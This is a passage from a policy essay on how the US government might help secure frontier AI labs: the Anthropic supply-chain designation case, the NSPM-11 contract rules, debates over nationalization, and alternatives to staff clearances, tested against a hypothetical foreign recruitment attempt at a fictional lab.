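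On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, this designation rested on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation even if the company meant well. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

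Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned Bot Mutiny report, she thought the law required deliberately subversive or deceptive acts for such a label. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

That would give the government considerable leverage, because nearly every lab trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also suggests that agencies could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing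 Bid*).

The government's supporters think a military customer needs this power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that the Pentagon faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid unrelated companies from dealing with Anthropic, as Hegseth tried to do.

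The facility clearance played little visible part in the fight. It didn't protect Anthropic, and withdrawing it was not among the three actions the company challenged in California. But a clearance usually comes with a contract, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. If Marram sold the Pentagon a model just to get its security engineers cleared, it would probably have to accept that term.

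The Pentagon put Anthropic under severe pressure but didn't gain control of it. The company lost business but kept its restrictions, owners and managers. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work, including work contractors do for it, but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

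The Commerce Department came closer to controlling a lab in June, when its export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer. Officials controlled what the lab released by sending a letter. A lab that refuses clearances to preserve its independence could still receive the same kind of order.

### Contracts that end for disobedience

Trump turned the lesson of the Anthropic dispute into general policy in NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that also offers labs help with security. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly violates this or the memorandum's other policies, agencies must end its contracts and subcontracts as far as the law allows.

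Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, but they must report each one in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. A lab in a dispute could keep its threat briefings through an exception, but it would know that officials might not renew the exception.

The rule could also cause a lab to lose its clearance indirectly. If Marram lost its only classified contract this way, it could also lose its facility clearance and access to secret warnings, even if nobody thought its engineers were a security risk.

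Agencies still have to write the policy into their contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government purchasing, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see how the rule would be written into an actual clause (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). The same article reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model when Trump signed the memorandum. Officials may be reluctant to enforce the rule against a company whose product they need.

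In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz describe this mutual dependence. Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues that the government cannot build the best models itself, so it has to create leverage over the companies that can. It offers them contracts and security partnerships, threatens to end the contracts, and buys from several labs so that no single one can dictate terms to it. He thinks Congress should write the main rules into law, since nobody has settled whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides the limits on military AI.

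### Would government control be a bad thing?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who popularized the idea of locking down the labs, expects them to move toward government control and welcomes it. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He suggested it could be a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government, and compared this arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies might stay private, but the project would in practice belong to the national security agencies.

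He mainly argues that superintelligence would be too powerful to leave to a company's chief executive. The government at least has a constitution, courts and a military chain of command that have long restrained powerful people. On this view, keeping officials out of the labs wouldn't prevent a dangerous concentration of power, because executives would hold the power instead.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, predicted in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the government would avoid taking over the labs outright and would instead increase its control through many separate measures as AI became more important to national security. Clearances and the other measures of 2026 fit this pattern well. Each seems reasonable by itself, and a lab could lose most of its independence without anyone deciding that it should.

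Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined the most centralized outcome, a merger of the leading projects, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would stop American labs from racing each other, but it might alarm China and intensify the race between the two countries. The effect on security is also uncertain. The government would have fewer sites to guard and more reason to guard them well, but the one remaining project would be an even more attractive target.

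Forethought tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Competing labs can expose each other's false claims and offer customers an alternative, and employees who object to one lab's conduct can move to another. A single project would have no domestic rival, and the few people in charge might use its AI for their own ends. In a later paper on AI-enabled coups, Forethought researchers warned that leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems would no longer need those people's cooperation.

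This is a strong argument against merging the labs, but it doesn't apply to small cleared teams, because five labs with three cleared engineers each are still five competitors. It applies more to government-owned data centers, especially if all the leading labs had to train their models there.

### Private companies with secret work

Supporters of clearances can point to the defense industry. Lockheed Martin has held government secrets for decades, but it still has private shareholders and a board that hires the chief executive. Thousands of smaller companies also hold clearances, and few people regard them as branches of the government.

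However, the government can exert control over a company it doesn't own. Lockheed sells most of its products to the US government and needs permission to sell weapons abroad, so officials already influence its most important decisions. In January 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to restrict share buybacks and dividends at contractors that were performing poorly. A lab that earns most of its money from ordinary customers can refuse government demands more easily, as Anthropic did, but it will have less freedom to refuse if its government business grows.

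The government could also buy influence as a shareholder. RUSI notes that Trump and other officials have favored taking stakes in AI companies, after the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A large stake might affect a lab's decisions more than a few clearances would.

A better argument for voluntary help is that it may prevent a harsher intervention later. If a foreign state stole a dangerous model, Congress might decide within weeks that private companies couldn't protect them. Congress made a similar decision about airport security. Airlines hired private companies to screen passengers until September 11, 2001, and two months after the attacks, Congress created a federal agency to take over the job.

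The airlines stayed private, so the comparison suggests that Congress might take over a lab's security without taking over its research. But security and research are hard to separate at a lab where security staff control who can use the weights. A lab that accepted limited help early would have more time to negotiate terms than one that asked for help after a disaster, and it might have to make fewer concessions.

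Nobody can show that early help would prevent a takeover. It could also make one easier, since officials would already know the staff and the buildings. The argument is most convincing for help that reduces the chance of theft and leaves the lab able to run without it.

### Limits that could prevent a takeover

NSPM-11 offers security partnerships only to "willing" companies, but companies need to be able to leave a partnership as well as decline one. RUSI warns that a lab the government has just declared a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. Giving every lab the same terms would help, because officials couldn't then press each company separately. Partnership agreements could also let a lab keep its own computers and a usable copy of its weights, and give it several months' notice before services end.

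The most useful protection may be to separate the government's security help from its purchases of a lab's models. If Marram's agreement with the NSA covered only threat briefings, a dispute over how the Pentagon uses Marram's models would be no reason to end the briefings.

Congress could also limit the reasons for withdrawing clearances. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court said that courts are usually reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which leaves room for such a law. It could bar officials from suspending a lab's clearances because of its public statements, its contract terms or an employee's political views, and require a separate decision on each person and a prompt hearing before someone outside the agency. Officials could still invent an acceptable reason, but they would have to defend it with evidence about that person.

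Independent oversight is harder to arrange because the overseers need clearances too. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate their own agencies. An overseer the president can fire may not restrain him for long, so a lab would be safer if its agreement also required regular reports to the congressional intelligence committees. Oversight by courts and by several committees controlled by different parties would be better still, though no arrangement guarantees that they will act.

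De Mooy's proposals for model testing would also suit security partnerships. She wants written decisions, a right of appeal to a different authority, and a fixed time limit after which a lab may release its model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Each year, agencies would publish how many models they had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. An agency that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

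Safety findings could stay public without exposing most secrets. De Mooy points out that the government long published the technical thresholds for export controls on encryption while keeping its own methods secret. An agency could similarly classify the questions it uses to test a model, but announce when the model crosses a published danger threshold. It would still need to delay publishing some findings, such as an unrepaired flaw that criminals could use immediately.

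Executive Order 13526 already forbids officials from classifying information to hide illegal acts or avoid embarrassment. A lab could reinforce this by agreeing beforehand that its test results remain its property and stay unclassified unless they contain government secrets. It could also have uncleared researchers run separate safety tests based on public information. If those tests found the same danger, the lab could publish the result without revealing what the NSA had told it, provided the cleared staff had not guided the work.

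## Could less than full clearance do the job?

A lab can get much of the protection it wants without a facility clearance, a cleared team and a SCIF of its own. It can vet staff itself, use the government's unclassified security services, borrow a secure room or follow strict public standards. But its staff usually still need a clearance to read a secret warning in full.

| Alternative | What the lab gets | What it still lacks | New law needed |
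|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting without clearance | Checks on the people who can reach the weights, including foreigners | Access to secrets | Little for private checks; probably some for government checks |
| Unclassified NSA support | Free network protection and threat reports without the secret parts | Secret details; much help with disloyal staff | None for Pentagon contractors |
| Borrowed SCIF | Full secret reports for its cleared staff | Direct protection for the weights | None, but staff still need clearances |
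| Public security standards | Stronger defenses that outsiders check | Intelligence about attackers, in most versions | An act of Congress for the strictest version |

### Vetting people without clearing them

Companies that handle export-controlled technology have for decades managed foreign employees with technology control plans, written rules on who may use what and under what conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

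An AI lab would have to adapt the logging. An aerospace company can log who opens a controlled drawing, but a lab's internal model can produce controlled information on request, even if nobody has stored it in a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer.

It also recommends matching the checks to the harm a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people.
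- Employees who use unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking knowledge, would also go through a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The lab would judge them by criteria from the government's clearance process, such as foreign influence and financial trouble.

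Marram's Canadian chief scientist, who can't get a clearance, could pass even the strictest of these checks and keep his job.

One section of the American arms-export rules offers a precedent for reviewing foreign contacts. Nationality alone doesn't rule a person out under this section. The company looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with a government's agents. The section is mainly for foreign companies that receive American defense technology, so an American lab could copy the test but couldn't rely on the section for permission.

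Vetting doesn't replace export licenses. If a job involves controlled technology, the lab may have to apply for a license for each foreign employee and keep that person away from the work until the license is granted. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese citizens. For military technical data, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese citizens. Just Security suggests excluding Chinese citizens from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but not from frontier models in general. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic went much further than that proposal.

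### The obstacle in California

A lab may want an outside investigator to vet people for its most sensitive jobs, for example by searching foreign company records. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports of this kind. An employer that orders one must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy.

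Giving the candidate a copy of the report causes the most trouble. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that the law in effect prevents companies from doing counterintelligence assessments, because a job candidate shouldn't see one. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. His concern is reasonable, because a spy who reads his own report learns what the investigators found and missed, and his service can use that to prepare the next applicant better.

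But the law doesn't forbid the check, and a lab can make consent a condition of a sensitive job. The consent rules also exempt reports that an employer orders because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. A lab can use this exemption when it suspects one engineer, but not when it wants to screen a whole team.

Lyons wants Congress to override the California law and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign control or influence. Just Security proposes a narrower override. Congress would remove only the procedural requirements that hinder vetting, only for defined sensitive AI jobs, and leave the state law's other protections in place.

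The narrower version seems better, because the right to a copy also protects innocent people. An investigator can confuse an engineer with someone who has the same name, and the engineer can't correct a mistake she never sees. If Congress takes away the copy, it should give her another way to challenge the result, such as a review by an official who can see the whole file.

### A government check that gives no reasons

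The government could also do the sensitive part itself. The lab would send a name to an agency, which would search its own files and reply only with a recommendation on access. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system in which the lab gets a pass or fail.

Other industries have used government checks that fall short of a full clearance. Port workers undergo identity, criminal and terrorism checks before getting unescorted access to secure areas. Chemical plants used to screen employees against the government's terrorist watchlist, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. An AI lab would need a search of counterintelligence files, which agencies guard more closely than a watchlist.

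NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum, lists help with vetting among the services agencies may offer, but a memorandum can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted. Mitch and colleagues think DCSA would need new authority to run tailored investigations of people who aren't seeking a clearance. ICRAA would probably not be an obstacle to these investigations, since it mainly regulates businesses that compile reports for a fee.

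Mitch and colleagues warn that outdated or incomplete records can lead to false alarms. Even a low error rate matters when spies are rare. Suppose Marram has 1,000 employees, of whom two are spies, and the check catches half of all spies but wrongly fails 1 percent of everyone else. It would fail one spy and about ten innocent people, and Marram would get the same answer for each of them, so it could not tell from the answers which one was the spy.

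If Marram submitted only the 50 people with access to the weights for the check, it would wrongly fail at most one of them in a typical round. It would also miss any spy among the other 950, which is acceptable only if they can't reach anything vital.

### What the NSA gives defense contractors

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020 to help protect defense contractors from foreign hackers. The center's free services include threat intelligence and searches for weak points in a company's internet-facing systems, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence. The NSA also offers contractors a filter that stops their computers from connecting to known malicious web domains. A company with a Pentagon contract or access to nonpublic Pentagon information qualifies, even without a facility clearance.

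The center grew from 10 partners to more than 100 in its first year, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Celebrates First Anniversary of Cyber Collaboration Center*. By May 2024 more than 1,000 had signed up, according to the NSA. That is around 1 percent of the defense industry, which common estimates put at 100,000 companies or more. But some partners are large service providers, so a fix at one of them can protect many other companies.

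AFCEA reports that in the center's first year, it disclosed five critical flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, for Microsoft to patch. In Defense Daily's *NSA Collaboration With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors*, Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, credits the center with some large disruption efforts after it combined contractors' information with intercepted foreign communications.

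The NSA itself reported most of these results, and they describe what the center did, not how many thefts it prevented. The Exchange disclosures are the most convincing, because a patch protects everyone who installs it, including labs that have never dealt with the NSA.

In NSPM-11, the White House offered labs "technical support similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", and this center is the obvious model for that support. Labs with Pentagon contracts should already qualify for its services.

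A frontier lab might gain less than a small contractor, because it can afford its own web filter. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical data that companies can get elsewhere. The expert wanted more of the broad assessments that help executives decide how much to spend on security, such as estimates of how strongly a state is targeting AI models.

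Expert advice and realistic tests could be more useful. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, points out that agencies can teach labs how to run secure facilities even when the agencies' intelligence is too secret to share. Some government red teams use classified intelligence to imitate foreign hackers. They can break into a lab's network with a foreign state's methods and show uncleared engineers the weakness they used, without revealing how the government learned of those methods. This partly solves the problem of turning a secret warning into a repair.

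Government tests can also last longer. Mitch and colleagues describe one in which CISA's red team spent eight months on a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three. But government teams are short of staff, and labs may hesitate to show officials their weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the lab's defenders watch the attack and work with the attackers.

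These measures do little to stop insiders. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files to an ordinary personal cloud account, and a filter for malicious domains would not have blocked the upload.

### Borrowing a secure room

A lab with a few cleared employees can avoid the cost of building a SCIF by sending them to someone else's, perhaps at an FBI field office, a national laboratory or a defense contractor. Some companies also rent accredited rooms to defense startups. ODNI's rules already allow organizations to share a SCIF by agreement, so this needs no new law.

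A lab that borrows a secure room loses time. If the room is an hour away and a report takes half an hour to read, each report takes an engineer two and a half hours, including travel. One report a week would take about 130 hours a year, which is manageable. One every working day would take more than 600 hours, or about a third of her working time, which would give the lab a good reason to want its own room. An urgent warning could also arrive at night, when the borrowed room is shut.

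The room is the easiest requirement to meet, though. The lab still needs a sponsor and has to satisfy DCSA about its foreign investors, unless an agency clears its staff some other way.

Agencies have cleared people faster in an emergency. In 2013, Reuters reported that the FBI had given scores of bank executives one-day clearances and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a secret video briefing about the hackers who were knocking bank websites offline. The same method could work for a lab's chief executive and head of security. But it depends on the government deciding to call them, and a single briefing would not replace a standing liaison. Hersman's proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would provide a permanent room and regular contacts.

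### Security rules without secrets

Public standards don't depend on intelligence. Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in existing security regimes. They count seven, but their table lists eight: the NISP and the regimes for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and contractors' sensitive unclassified data. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

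They concluded that a regime needs a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. They then outlined four models for AI:

| Model | Who takes part | Who runs it | Main penalty | Security, as rated by Mitch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Fines and suspended operations | High |
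| Authorization for federal use | Labs whose models agencies use | An extension of FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for agencies | Loss of federal business | Medium |
| Industry certification | Labs that choose to join | An industry consortium, with outside auditors | Public loss of certification | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Labs that want help | The labs and existing agencies | None | Low |

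Only the last model makes sharing agencies' intelligence with labs a main feature. In the others, most of the information goes to whoever checks compliance. Under the first, for example, labs would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. But the government could combine the models, and there is no obvious reason agencies shouldn't also tell a strictly regulated lab who is attacking it.

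The first model sorts labs by the computing power they use in training. Those that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to keep skilled state hackers away from their weights, but could largely choose how. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million, with a suggested cap of 2 percent of annual revenue. The regulator could also stop a lab from training new AI models.

Its "high" rating is relative, since its toughest standards are generally meant to reach SL3 and SL4. The federal-use model would require the equivalent of SL5, but only from labs whose AI models handle Secret or Top Secret data. The ratings are the researchers' judgment, as nobody has tried any of these models on frontier labs.

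The first model needs an act of Congress. The White House budget office could start the second with a policy memo, followed by a change to federal purchasing rules. Labs could set up the third on their own, and existing powers could cover most of the fourth. Laws can also lapse, as happened in July 2023, when the chemical security program and its employee screening ended because Congress didn't renew the program.

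### A state recruits Marram's staff

Foreign recruitment of lab staff is a realistic test of these alternatives. Defense One (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told a July hearing that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. Feith told Congress in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that American counterintelligence has to follow important technology into private labs.

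Lyons testified that Chinese talent programs offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more. Much of the recruiting is legal until someone takes a trade secret. Researchers often don't know who is recruiting them, because the first contact may be an ordinary conference invitation.

Suppose an informant tells an American agency that a foreign service is recruiting at Marram through a consulting firm called Larkfield. One of the 40 people on the model-training team has taken Larkfield's money, but the informant doesn't know who. The agency approves one unclassified sentence for Marram: "A foreign state is using paid consulting work to recruit your researchers."

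#### With vetting

Marram can ask everyone with sensitive access about outside income and foreign contacts. It should ask people of every nationality, because a foreign service can recruit anyone and federal law restricts discrimination by national origin. An innocent researcher who once gave Larkfield a paid talk might mention it. A spy would probably lie, but if the lie came out, it could give Marram grounds to dismiss him.

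If Marram hired an investigator to screen the whole team, ICRAA's rules on notice, consent and copies would apply, because Marram wouldn't suspect anyone in particular. The spy would then know that an investigation had begun.

A government check could work better. The agency could compare the team's names with payments from Larkfield and recommend that one person lose access to the weights. Marram could move him to other work the same day without learning why. If the agency's files contained nothing about him, he would pass, and Marram might trust him more.

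#### With NSA support

The NSA could add Larkfield's website to its list of blocked domains without giving a reason. If Marram could see which of its computers had tried to reach the site, it would have a short list of people to ask. This would fail if the spy used only his own phone. The NSA could also describe how such recruiters work so that staff could recognize an approach. For example, a recruiter might pay for a harmless report and then ask for more detail each time.

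#### With a borrowed SCIF

One of Marram's cleared engineers could read the full report and learn about Larkfield and the training team. She could then focus on the team's 40 people instead of the whole company, and review their file transfers if that was already part of her job. She couldn't tell her uncleared colleagues why she was interested in that team.

If nobody at Marram had a clearance, the FBI could offer the chief executive a one-day clearance, as it did with the bankers. He would know what to worry about but could not discuss it with anyone at the company.

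#### With security standards

Strict standards would protect Marram even if the informant had never come forward. If the rules required two people present for any work on the weights and capped outgoing data, the recruited researcher would struggle to copy the weights alone. But he could still describe a training method to Larkfield from memory.

The standards wouldn't help Marram find him. Under the government-enforced model, a recruitment attempt probably wouldn't count as a serious incident until he had taken something or gained access he shouldn't have. Of the four alternatives, only the government check has a good chance of pointing to the right person, but it would give Marram only a recommendation, and it is the one that agencies most clearly lack the legal authority to carry out.
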